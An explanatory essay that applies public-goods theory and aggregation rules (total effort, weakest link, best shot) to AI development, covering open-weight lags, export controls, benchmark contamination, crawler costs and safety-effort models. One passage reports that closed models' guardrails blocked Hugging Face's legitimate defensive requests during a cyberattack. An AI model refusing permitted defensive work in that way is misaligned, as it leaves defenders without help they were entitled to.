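# Collective action on AI: what kind of good is at stake, and how many actors the outcome depends on

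## Background: kinds of goods and how separate efforts combine

In a collective action problem, the result depends on several actors, and if each acts alone, all of them may end up worse off than they could be. Economists and political scientists worked out the theory with taxes, trade unions and armies in mind. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because no single company or government decides how the technology turns out. In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum (2021) define collective action as the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result, which covers anything from two rival firms to every state in the world. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, argues that making each AI system reliable is not enough to avoid all the risks, because several developers or nations can each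 act sensibly and still bring about something none of them wants.

Suppose two AI developers each have a new model almost ready, and each can either test it for three more months or rush to release it now. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1. Rushing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. Each developer therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both rush is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice.

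The same two developers could instead face a coordination problem, in which each actor wants to do what the others do. Suppose each must pick a message format, A or B, so that its AI agents can exchange messages with the other developer's agents. Each gets 3 if the formats match and nothing if they differ, so neither has any reason to cheat. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. The difficulty is settling on one of them. This problem belongs under the same general heading because the developers may still pick different formats and get nothing.

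The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* makes the same main distinction, between adversarial AI competition and common platforms for AI, and adds that collective action is generally easier when interests converge. But the subject matter alone does not determine which category a case belongs to. If lawsuits over a faulty model cut the lone rusher's payoff from 4 to 2.5, testing becomes the better reply to a rival that tests, while rushing remains the better reply to a rival that rushes. There are then two equilibria, and each developer will test if it expects the other to. Similarly, the institute considers AI races dangerous only if the individual interest in speed diverges from the collective interest in safety.

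### Who benefits: excludability and rivalry

Payoffs show that interests diverge, but not why. The kind of good at stake is part of the reason. A good is excludable if someone can prevent people from using it. It is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: an uncrowded bridge with a toll gate |
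| **Hard to exclude people from** | Common-pool resource: orchard nectar that any neighbour's bees can reach | Public good: national defence |

A toll collector can turn a driver away from a bridge, even though one more car takes nothing from the other drivers. By contrast, nobody can keep bees away from nectar, and every visit leaves less for other hives.

Different people contributed different parts of this table. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied the idea of non-rival consumption in 1954, in a paper less than three pages long. In his definition, one person's consumption of a collective good "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". In symbols, let X be the total amount of a good and cᵢ the amount that person i consumes. For bread, the individual amounts add up to the total:

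c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = X

For Samuelson's collective good, everyone consumes the whole of it:

cᵢ = X for every person i

Because all the users consume the same unit, the good is worth having if the total they would pay for it exceeds its cost. If three developers value a set of safety tests at $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000, and the tests cost $60,000 to write, then they are worth writing, although no developer would pay for them alone. Samuelson traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

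The exclusion criterion came from a different source. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Richard Musgrave, an economist of public finance, was the first to define public goods by both criteria, in a paper he gave in 1966 and published in 1969, and the four-cell table first appeared in a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave. James Buchanan had already argued in 1965 that small clubs can efficiently provide some jointly consumed goods if they can keep outsiders out, which is the idea behind the club cell.

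Musgrave and Samuelson argued for years about whether exclusion or non-rivalry matters more. Musgrave at first held that exclusion did, because people who know that nobody can shut them out will not pay, so the market fails. Samuelson replied that one could put a toll collector on an uncrowded road, but turning a driver away would be pure waste because an extra driver costs society nothing. Musgrave eventually accepted that non-rivalry is the more basic property where both are present. Samuelson seems to have been right about efficiency, but whether a private supplier can recover the cost still depends on exclusion. Exclusion is also the property that people can change. Television was once free to anyone with an aerial, and then broadcasters found ways to charge for it, though one household's viewing still took nothing from another's.

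Both properties also come in degrees. Stephen Enke, an early critic of Samuelson, pointed out that highways, libraries and police forces fit neither extreme, because each user gets better service when fewer other people use them. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson conceded that many real cases are blends of his two extremes.

Musgrave put the blends into a formula. Picture two neighbours on a stream who each pay for water treatment, in amounts y₁ and y₂. The first neighbour enjoys

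y₁ + γy₂

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the second neighbour's spending does nothing for the first, and treatment is a private good. At γ = 1 each benefits fully from both payments. Anything in between is a partial spillover, a spillover being a benefit or harm that reaches actors other than the one who produced it.

How excludable a good is usually depends on the cost of keeping people out. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) treated a good as non-excludable when exclusion is infeasible or uneconomic, even if it is physically possible. He also defined collective goods relative to a particular group. A parade is a collective good for everyone who lives in the tall buildings along the route, but looks like a private good to people who must buy a seat in the stands. Calling something a public good therefore doesn't imply that it benefits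 everyone. A tariff is a public good for the industry that lobbied for it, but the industry's customers would be better off without it.

(Olson's own definition rests on exclusion alone, so some of what he calls a public good would now go under common-pool resources. It is worth keeping in mind when reading him.)

### Free riding

Olson is best known for his argument about free riding, which means enjoying a good that others provide while contributing little or nothing. The observation arguably goes back to Plato, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Musgrave stated it for public services in a 1939 footnote, and Buchanan brought the phrase "free rider" into public finance in 1964. Olson extended the argument from taxes to nearly every group with a common aim, including unions, cartels and lobbies.

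To illustrate Olson's reasoning, suppose 100 firms would all gain from a shared good, and each contribution costs the contributor $10 and brings every firm $1. Each contribution brings the group $100, and if all 100 firms contribute, each comes out $90 ahead. But a firm that contributes gets only $1 back from its own $10, which leaves it $9 worse off than if it had kept its money. If each firm considers only its own gain, none contributes. Olson thought that fear of setting off a wave of refusals would not make a firm pay, at least in a large group, because one missing payment does not noticeably raise the burden on anyone else, so nobody reacts to it.

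He offered the state as evidence. Governments can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and they provide the law and order that other economic activity needs, yet no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary dues. This is good evidence that voluntary giving falls short, but weaker evidence that nobody gives, and some people do make gifts to their governments. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared resources, notes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", which is stronger than what he wrote. He made an explicit exception for small groups, where he expected some voluntary contribution, though usually less than would be best for the group, with the larger members contributing a disproportionate share. The exception matters a good deal for AI because only a few companies train the most capable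 models, even if the results affect hundreds of millions of people.

### Whose effort decides: the three aggregation rules

Olson's argument assumes that contributions add together, so one firm's contribution goes unnoticed because it is a small part of a large total. Musgrave's formula for the two neighbours also adds their payments together. But contributions can combine in other ways. If each of 100 people looks after one stretch of a sea wall, everybody will notice if one of them does nothing.

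Excludability and rivalry describe who gets a shared good once it exists and what their use leaves for others. A second question is whose effort determines how much of the good there is. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the theory of public goods had traditionally treated the available amount as the simple sum of the individual amounts, and he added two alternatives. Each such rule for how separate efforts combine into the level of the good that everyone gets is called an aggregation rule. Let xᵢ be the effort of actor i and X the resulting level of the good. The table shows the result of each rule for three actors whose efforts are 2, 5 and 8.

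| Rule | Formula | Level at efforts 2, 5, 8 | If the 2 becomes 3 | If the 8 becomes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Under the total-effort rule, extra work helps equally no matter who does it. Under the weakest-link rule, only the least careful actor can raise the level, and anything the other two do beyond 2 is wasted. Under the best-shot rule, only the leader's effort counts. If the middle actor moves from 5 to 6, everyone benefits under the total-effort rule, but nothing changes under the other two rules.

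Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a literal chain, in which each member of the community is responsible for one link and any member can therefore make the whole chain fail. The best shot fits a community that needs a single prize of overwhelming importance, which any member's attempt has some chance of winning. The rule for combining efforts also affects how far people undersupply the good when left to themselves, and the undersupply in the weakest-link case is less severe than one might expect. Like Samuelson's two kinds of good, the weakest link and the best shot are extreme cases. If a sea wall has one low stretch, the nearest fields flood first and the far ones later or never, so the height of the other stretches still matters somewhat.

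Scott Barrett, who writes on international cooperation, later used the same three rules to sort global public goods, calling them aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the long-run consequences of AI, reproduces his table, which also includes mutual restraint and coordination. In mutual restraint, actors supply a good by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. In coordination, they supply it by all doing the same thing, such as keeping a common standard for measuring time. Neither category has its own formula, and both can overlap with the other three. For example, a ban that fails as soon as one country breaks it involves both mutual restraint and a weakest link.

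### Both classifications applied to AI

AI Impacts used Barrett's categories to sort the problems that would arise if governments led the development of an AI far more capable than people. De Neufville and Baum took a broader view. They reviewed existing work on AI and collective action, found it poorly grounded in social science research on collective action, and wrote a primer to fill that gap. The primer also surveys AI races and three types of solution. Most relevant here, it considers both whether the goods in a collective action situation are excludable or rivalrous and whether the outcome depends on a single actor or on some combination of actors.

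In his own summary of the paper, de Neufville (2021) offers the rule of thumb that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous, because the supplier can limit its use to those who have paid and there is no shortage to fight over. This is plausible as a claim about incentives, but Samuelson's toll example is an objection to reading it as advice, because the toll that funds the bridge also keeps off drivers who could have crossed at no extra cost. Similarly, an AI company that sells its safety findings to subscribers can fund its work, but it shuts out everyone who cannot afford the subscription.

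De Neufville phrases the second question as whether success depends primarily on one actor's effort or requires many actors to contribute something. Hirshleifer's rules make this distinction more exact. A best-shot good depends on one actor and a total-effort good on many, but a weakest-link good fits both descriptions, because everyone has to contribute and the actor who contributes least sets the level. A reader told only that "many actors are needed" could conclude that a broad coalition is enough, when a coalition missing just one actor may achieve nothing.

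The kind of good does not determine how separate efforts combine, as protection from an infectious disease shows. This protection is a public good because, when an outbreak ends, no country can keep its neighbours from benefiting, and one country's safety takes nothing away from another's. Yet Barrett's table lists the disease twice. Suppressing an outbreak at its source is a single best effort, since one capable team that arrives in time protects everybody. Eradication is a weakest-link good, because the virus survives wherever the vaccination campaign is weakest. In a third stage, between these two, the disease is widespread and a traveller's risk of catching it depends roughly on the number of cases worldwide. The total-effort rule applies then, because every country's vaccinations lower that risk a little.

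The four-cell table would put all three stages in the same cell, so a health minister with money to spare would still not know whether to spend it on the best response team, the country with the weakest campaign, or wherever a vaccination is cheapest. The aggregation rules, in turn, don't distinguish between goods that everyone can use and goods that some can be denied. Suppose the world needs a vaccine and one laboratory's success is enough. This is a best-shot problem whether the laboratory publishes the recipe, which makes the knowledge a public good, or licenses it to countries that pay, which makes it a club good. But under licensing, countries without a licence go without the vaccine.

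## Which AI-related goods can be withheld and which are used up

The laboratory with the vaccine recipe decides whether the recipe becomes a public good or a club good. AI developers make the same decision with each release, and one company may sell access to one model while giving another away. The four-cell table can therefore be used to classify individual parts of AI, but not AI as a whole.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Developers either keep the weights on machines they control (closed weights) or let anyone download them (open weights). A hosted model runs on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and customers send it queries over the internet.

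| Good | Can someone keep people out? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing time | Yes. Owners choose their customers, and governments can restrict exports. | Yes. A chip that is busy with one job cannot run another. | Private good |
| Closed model weights | Yes, as long as they stay secret. | No. A copy works as well as the original and takes nothing from it. | Club good, often with a single member |
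| Access to a hosted model | Yes. The host can demand payment or refuse a request. | Only when the servers are full. | Club good, closer to a private good at busy hours |
| Open weights | No, once copies are in circulation. | No, for the same reason as closed weights. | Public good |
| Public web data | Partly. A site can block crawlers or demand a login, but then it is less public. | The text, no. The servers that deliver it, yes. | Public good that depends on a common-pool resource |
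| Published evaluation tools | No. Anyone can download the questions. | Running a test, no. Training a model on its questions, yes. | Public good as software, common-pool resource as a measure |
| Expert staff | Yes. Employers hire them under contract. | Yes. An hour on one project is an hour lost to the others. | Private good |
| A low risk of catastrophe | No. Nobody can leave a neighbour out of it. | No. One person's safety does not reduce another's. | Public good |

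These are typical cases, and some goods easily change category. An evaluation tool becomes a club good if its owner keeps the questions secret. Expert staff are a private good, but their knowledge isn't rivalrous, so an engineer who changes jobs can take her old employer's methods with her while the old employer keeps using them.

### One system, several goods

Suppose a company's servers can answer 100 queries a minute. At 60 queries a minute, an extra query doesn't affect other users, as on the uncrowded bridge. At 100, an extra query has to wait or displace another. If the company copies the model's weights to a second set of servers, the first set runs exactly as before, but the second set needs chips that then can't be used for anything else. The product therefore combines non-rivalrous weights with the rivalrous chips needed to run them.

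Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, separates five layers of AI along these lines: energy, computing power, data, models, and shared knowledge and evaluation. In his account, computing power is the most clearly rival layer. It is also the natural layer to restrict, because outsiders can detect and measure it and very few firms make the chips. Model weights are non-rival once released.

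Releasing a model's weights openly does not remove the need for scarce chips. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, the open-weight model Kimi K3 is too large for people to realistically run on their own machines. Most of its users presumably pay someone else for computing time, even if the weights are free.

It is easy to lose track of which of the two goods a measurement is about. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, treat language models as "quasi-public goods" and try to score how public each one is. For rivalry they use a congestion point q\*, the load a model can carry, and compare it with its actual load Q:

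non-rivalry = q\* / (q\* + Q)

With a congestion point of 100 queries a minute, the non-rivalry score is 0.8 at a load of 25 and 0.5 at a load of 100. The score starts to fall with the first query, before anyone has to wait, so it measures how crowded a service is rather than whether anyone loses by it. Applied to five model families, the method gives the closed model Claude 0.98 and the open-weight model Qwen only 0.30. The open model scores lower because the inputs are rate limits on the hosted services and counts of users or downloads, which reflect competition for servers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of Qwen on her own hardware doesn't compete for those servers.

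### Exclusion as a choice

A developer can exclude people by keeping a model's weights secret, charging for access or attaching a licence to the download. A government can do so by restricting exports. Developers have repeatedly changed how open their models are. In RedMonk's account, as @IT summarises it, OpenAI released GPT-2 openly, closed GPT-3 and then returned to open weights with gpt-oss, while Meta went from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Alibaba offers a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but limits commercial use of the largest version. Of the 96 models RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form.

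Zhang and Zhang offer a theory of when a firm restricts access to its technology. Excluding more people raises revenue now, but the firm loses future users, outside improvements to its technology, and reputation. It keeps raising the barrier until the revenue gained from raising it further only matches the future loss. Their example is OpenAI, whose score on their overall index falls from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4. The exact size of the drop means little because it depends on their choice of indicators, though few people would dispute the direction. The series stops in 2023, before gpt-oss, so it leaves out the turn back towards openness.

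Licences are a weak way to withhold a model. Legal opinion is divided on whether copyright covers model weights, and this uncertainty affects how developers respond to distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). @IT notes that developers who object to distillation complain of a breach of their terms of service, not copyright infringement.

Export controls instead exclude people from an input. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described new American rules on how data centres may rent computing capacity to Chinese customers, who had been renting it elsewhere in Asia. The rules left some capacity in the region unused. Idle chips are the closest AI comes to Samuelson's uncrowded road, because another customer could use them without taking capacity from anyone else. The American government accepts this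 waste because it cares who the customers are.

OpenAI made a similar decision about part of a single product. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its own safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme named Daybreak, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

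OpenAI's reason for this restriction is the worry that some people would use the full features to harm others, not scarcity. One more user would take some computing time, as any customer does, but would leave the weights unchanged. Unlike an extra driver on Samuelson's road, an extra attacker may do society a great deal of harm, so excluding people can be worthwhile here even if it earns no money.

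Filtering requests can also block defenders. When the model-hosting company Hugging Face came under a cyberattack, it turned to closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked its requests. @IT reports that the company defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had no such restrictions. A defender studying an attack asks many of the same questions as the attacker, so a filter that looks only at the request can't easily distinguish them. Granting access by identity, as with OpenAI's testers, works better, but only for the defenders on the list.

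### How exclusion erodes

A developer may keep a model's weights secret for years. It is harder to keep others from getting similar capabilities, because someone else eventually trains a model that is about as good and gives it away.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. It estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, scores 153.5. Individual models' scores are quite uncertain. The top of Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 159.3, which is above its central estimate for GPT-5.5.

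Other readings differ, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, entry of October 2025 | Overall capability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Overall capability, average | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) | Cyber skills, best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
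| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Days taken to reach an earlier frontier score, best open-weight model on 3 December | 93 days |

On the same December day, Raschka estimated that another open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, lagged by 177 days. The short lags are for whichever open model was best at the time.

They may also be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Both show essentially the same trend, but the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's figure of four months, the gap would be closer to eight. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, though. People with private questions do not want to send them to a developer's own servers, so they may run open Chinese models through outside hosting firms.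 A host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

Other kinds of exclusion also affect the lag. Tom's Hardware cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla of three to six months, and suggests that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could together lengthen the lag to about nine months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. The nine-month figure is a guess based on a few weeks of news, and Raschka's figure of 93 days came shortly afterwards. It is still plausible that keeping weights secret holds competitors back for longer if they also lack chips and cannot learn from a closed model's answers.

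The gap between closed and open-weight models seems to have narrowed on cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. It estimates this time at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's collection found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

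If open-weight models trail Astra by six or seven months, one with comparable cyber skills would appear around the spring of 2027. It might take longer, since Astra was a large step and an average lag is a poor guide to any one step. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released. OpenAI's restriction probably gives defenders months to prepare, and how much that helps depends on how they use the time.

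### A benchmark that training wears out

Common-pool resources are the opposite case, hard to withhold and easy to use up. Published benchmarks are an odd example, because anyone can copy the questions for free and only their value as a measure gets used up. A customer can learn something about a model's skill from a test score only if the model hasn't already seen the answers.

Suppose ten developers rely on the same benchmark, and trustworthy scores are worth 10 to each. Training on the questions gives a developer a flattering score, worth 3, but lowers the benchmark's value by 1 for all ten. The developer's own net gain is 2. But if all ten do it, each gains 3 and loses 10, and the benchmark is worthless. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers collect training text from the web in bulk. If the questions and answers are on the web, a developer that doesn't filter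 them out will train on them.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, went through something like this. A model passes a problem if its code changes pass a set of automatic checks, and for a while developers competed on the score. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Some of the problems had been in frontier models' training data. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

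Only the first of these findings is a common-pool problem. A faulty check is already faulty when it is published, so restraint by developers would not have fixed it. It better fits the view of Garrido-Merchán, who regards benchmarks as non-rival in use but dependent on upkeep that few want to pay for. He also attributes contamination to poor maintenance. That is partly right, since a steady supply of new questions would keep a benchmark useful, but it understates the responsibility of developers who train on the old ones.

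Fish stocks can recover if the boats stay in port, but restraint does little for a benchmark once a model has learned its answers, because that model keeps them and later models will probably train on the same text. The usual protection is to keep the questions private, which makes the test a club good and prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions. Publishing SWE-bench Verified exposed its problems to training, but it also let people find flaws in them.

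### Websites that carry the load

Crawlers, the programs that collect text and images from the web, don't use up what they copy. A Wikipedia article is the same after a million downloads. But every download uses server capacity, which the servers' owners pay for.

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), published by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. The foundation attributed the growth mostly to automated programs gathering material for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but accounted for at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. This is because human readers tend to visit the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a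 central data centre. The 65% covers bots of every kind, including search engines, so AI crawlers account for only part of it.

A single crawler can noticeably raise a smaller site's costs. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it over $5,000 in bandwidth charges. When the site blocked AI crawlers, traffic from downloaded files fell by 75%.

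The load is a common-pool problem because each crawler's operator gets the data while the site pays for the delivery. An operator has little reason to avoid downloading the same file twice if doing so saves some programming. But the Read the Docs figures also suggest that websites are not a pure common-pool resource, since blocking crawlers worked, at least in 2024. Stricter barriers, such as logins, also turn away human readers and researchers, and some crawlers disguise themselves as ordinary visitors. Rights-holders have also restricted reuse for AI training more often, and Garrido-Merchán notes that this is shrinking the supply of good, openly licensed data. If that continues, heavy use by some will have turned part of the open web into a club good for everyone.

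### Free results from scarce inputs

Safety raises the opposite question, of how a good that nobody can withhold depends on goods that people withhold all the time. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, divide the matter into three layers:

- The technical layer contains the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with testing frameworks and safety protocols that people can share widely without reducing their value.
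- The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it, which gains from wide participation, though the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few places.
- The institutional layer contains governance frameworks and procedures for responding to incidents. Others can copy a procedure freely, but the trained people who make it work are scarce.

Underneath all three are the inputs. Computing power, research funding and specialised talent are both rivalrous and excludable, whereas the knowledge that comes out of safety research is often neither. Take a new method for finding dangerous behaviour in a model. If it took five researchers and 1,000 chips for a year, nobody else could have used those people and chips in that time. After publication, a thousand laboratories can read the method at once. But each of them needs chips and staff of its own to apply it,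 so scarcity returns at the point of use. (Who gains from such research, and who should therefore pay for it, depends on spillovers that need a longer treatment.)

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that when a safety measure also makes AI more capable, competition between states may compromise the measure's non-rivalry and non-excludability. They are right about excludability, since governments may keep such techniques secret to preserve an advantage. But their point about rivalry seems to conflate the technique with the lead it provides. If a second country learns the technique, it still works just as well for the first. The first country does lose its lead, which is rivalrous because two countries cannot both be ahead. Reminding a government that the technique will work just as well after it is shared will therefore not persuade it to share if it values the lead.

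The report also leaves open whether safety knowledge is itself the public good or a tool for producing one, as medical knowledge is a tool for public health. The second reading seems more useful, because a government can have every safety paper and still be at risk from a reckless developer.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, uses "digital public good" to mean software or data certified against a standard of nine indicators. These include an open licence, compliance with privacy law, relevance to the UN's development goals and a design that does no harm. This definition is narrower and more moral than the economist's, which requires only that a good be non-excludable and non-rivalrous. Open weights that help people write malware would still meet the economist's definition, but they should fail the certification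 standard.

Hardly any AI systems have qualified for the registry, which held 241 verified goods at the beginning of 2026. In late 2025, its AI category had only a few submissions under tentative review. The university's rector writes in a foreword that no AI system has received formal recognition. The open questions are how to treat training data, which developers often cannot or will not publish, and how to prove that a system does no harm when most of the harm depends on how people later use it.

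People also disagree about whether openness is all or nothing. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, counts an AI system as open source only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it, and have access to the parameters, the code and detailed information about the data. The people whom Stinckwich and colleagues consulted mostly saw openness as a matter of degree, since a developer may release weights but no data, or release in stages. That view fits the facts better, but certifying a system as open still requires a cutoff.

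Both studies conclude that formal free access is not enough. The UN study notes that few have the data, computing power and skills to use what a licence opens to everyone. In the survey of 37 people, respondents from countries less prepared for AI gave relatively more weight to free access, local languages and training. The sample is too small for a strong regional comparison, but the result is consistent with the classification, which would predict that a public good that needs private goods to run is most useful to those who already have them.

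### Whether charging brings interests into line

A hosted model is the obvious test of de Neufville's rule of thumb that interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous. The model becomes rivalrous at busy hours, so this test assumes that the servers have spare capacity.

Suppose each additional subscriber costs an AI developer $2 a month in computing time, and three people value a subscription at $100, $20 and $5 a month. If the developer has to set a single price, it earns $98 after computing costs by charging $100, $36 by charging $20 to two subscribers, or $9 by charging $5 to all three. It therefore charges $100, and the other two people go without, although serving them would have cost $4 and been worth $25 to them. Excludability lets the developer fund the model, but the most profitable price leaves the group as a whole $21 a month worse off than if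 all three were served.

The developer could close most of this gap by charging each person a different price. Free tiers and cheaper plans roughly attempt this, and they work better for software than for bridges because a developer can offer a slower or more limited version at little cost. De Neufville's claim is much stronger where suppliers can do this.

Zhang and Zhang derive a general version of the objection. In their model, firms always exclude more people than a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would, because a firm ignores the benefits of openness that go to others. This result depends on their treatment of harm, which grows with usage and market share but not directly with openness, while benefits do grow with openness. With dangerous cyber skills, openness clearly can add directly to harm, and a planner might then want more exclusion than the firm does. The model therefore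 describes a translation tool fairly well but Astra's restricted features poorly.

Erosion also weakens the claim. A developer can only charge for what people cannot get free elsewhere, and if the lag is a few months, that is how long its best model has no free equivalent. After that, it can still sell convenience, reliability and computing time, but those are closer to private goods.

Some open-weight developers give away a non-rivalrous good, the model, and charge for something else that customers need with it. According to @IT, Nvidia releases models in the hope of selling more chips, IBM sells consulting and software around its own, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to draw customers to their cloud services. Developers without such a product or service to sell have a harder time, and RedMonk suspects that this is one reason some of them have closed their models.

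The Wikimedia Foundation makes a similar split. It keeps its articles free for everyone and sells a separate high-volume feed to companies that want the text in bulk, so that those who put the most load on its servers can pay for it.

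## How the total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot rules change incentives

Suppliers can charge only for goods they can withhold. A developer can't withhold a low risk of catastrophe from people who don't pay for it, so how much safety everyone gets depends on what each developer gains from its own effort. That gain depends on how the developers' efforts combine.

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studied this for computer systems that many programmers and administrators keep running. Actor i chooses an effort xᵢ. F combines everyone's efforts into one number, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum, and the system works with probability P(F). If it works, actor i receives vᵢ. Whether or not it works, actor i pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is therefore

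vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

Varian assumes that P rises with F, but that each further unit adds less than the one before.

Take four AI developers with a common safety problem. A unit of effort costs each of them 1. Three high-stakes developers value success at 10 each, and one low-stakes developer values it at only 2. Let

P(F) = 1 − e^(−F)

so that the chance of success is 0.63 at F = 1, 0.86 at F = 2 and 0.95 at F = 3. This formula is convenient because a small increase in F raises the chance of success by that increase times the remaining chance of failure. A developer working alone therefore keeps adding effort until its value times the chance of failure has fallen to 1, the cost of another unit. With a value of 10 it stops when the chance of failure is 1 in 10, which takes 2.30 units of effort (the natural logarithm of 10). With a value of 2 it stops at an even chance, after 0.69 units. Call these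 amounts the developers' preferred levels.

### Total effort

Under the total-effort rule, F is the sum of all efforts. If the others already supply 1 unit, a high-stakes developer adds 1.30 to reach its preferred 2.30, and if they already supply 2.30 it adds nothing. In general, actor i stops where

vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ

Here P′(F) is the rate at which the chance of success rises with further effort. The low-stakes developer would stop adding effort once the total reached 0.69. The high-stakes developers bring the total to 2.30, so the low-stakes developer contributes nothing, and the chance of success is 0.90. The total and the chance of success are the same whether one high-stakes developer supplies all the effort or each supplies 0.77.

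Varian finds that if actors' ratios of value to cost all differ, the actor with the highest ratio does all the work, even if its lead is tiny. Real groups rarely divide work this unevenly. The result assumes that later units of effort cost an actor no more than the first. If each additional unit cost more, several actors might contribute.

For the group as a whole, extra effort is worth the sum of all four values, 32, times the chance of failure. It still costs only 1 per unit, because one developer can supply it. The best total is where

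(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)P′(F) = c

The group would stop when the chance of failure had fallen to 1 in 32, which takes 3.47 units and gives a chance of success of about 0.97. Failure is about three times as likely in equilibrium as at this optimum, because each high-stakes developer ignores what its work is worth to the other three.

The developer that can do the work at the lowest cost may also leave it to others. If the low-stakes developer could supply effort at half the cost, the group would want it to do everything. But its ratio of value to cost would be only 4, against 10 for the others, so it would still free-ride.

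### Weakest link

When F is the minimum, effort beyond the lowest contribution achieves nothing. Each developer therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to its own preferred level. The low-stakes developer stops at an effort of 0.69, so the other three have no reason to do more. This limits the chance of success to at most 0.50, although those three would willingly have put in the effort for a 0.90 chance.

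Raising the minimum by one unit takes a unit from everybody. The optimum therefore sets the group's total benefit against its total cost:

(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)P′(x) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄

The values add up to 32 and the costs add up to 4, so the group should increase effort until the chance of failure falls to 4 in 32. Each developer's effort, x, is then 2.08 units, and the chance of success is 0.875. This is lower than the optimum of 0.97 under total effort because reliability costs four times as much here.

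The loss from acting separately is much greater under the weakest-link rule than under total effort. The four payoffs add up to 26.5 out of a possible 27.5 in the total-effort equilibrium, and to 13.2 out of a possible 19.7 in the best weakest-link equilibrium.

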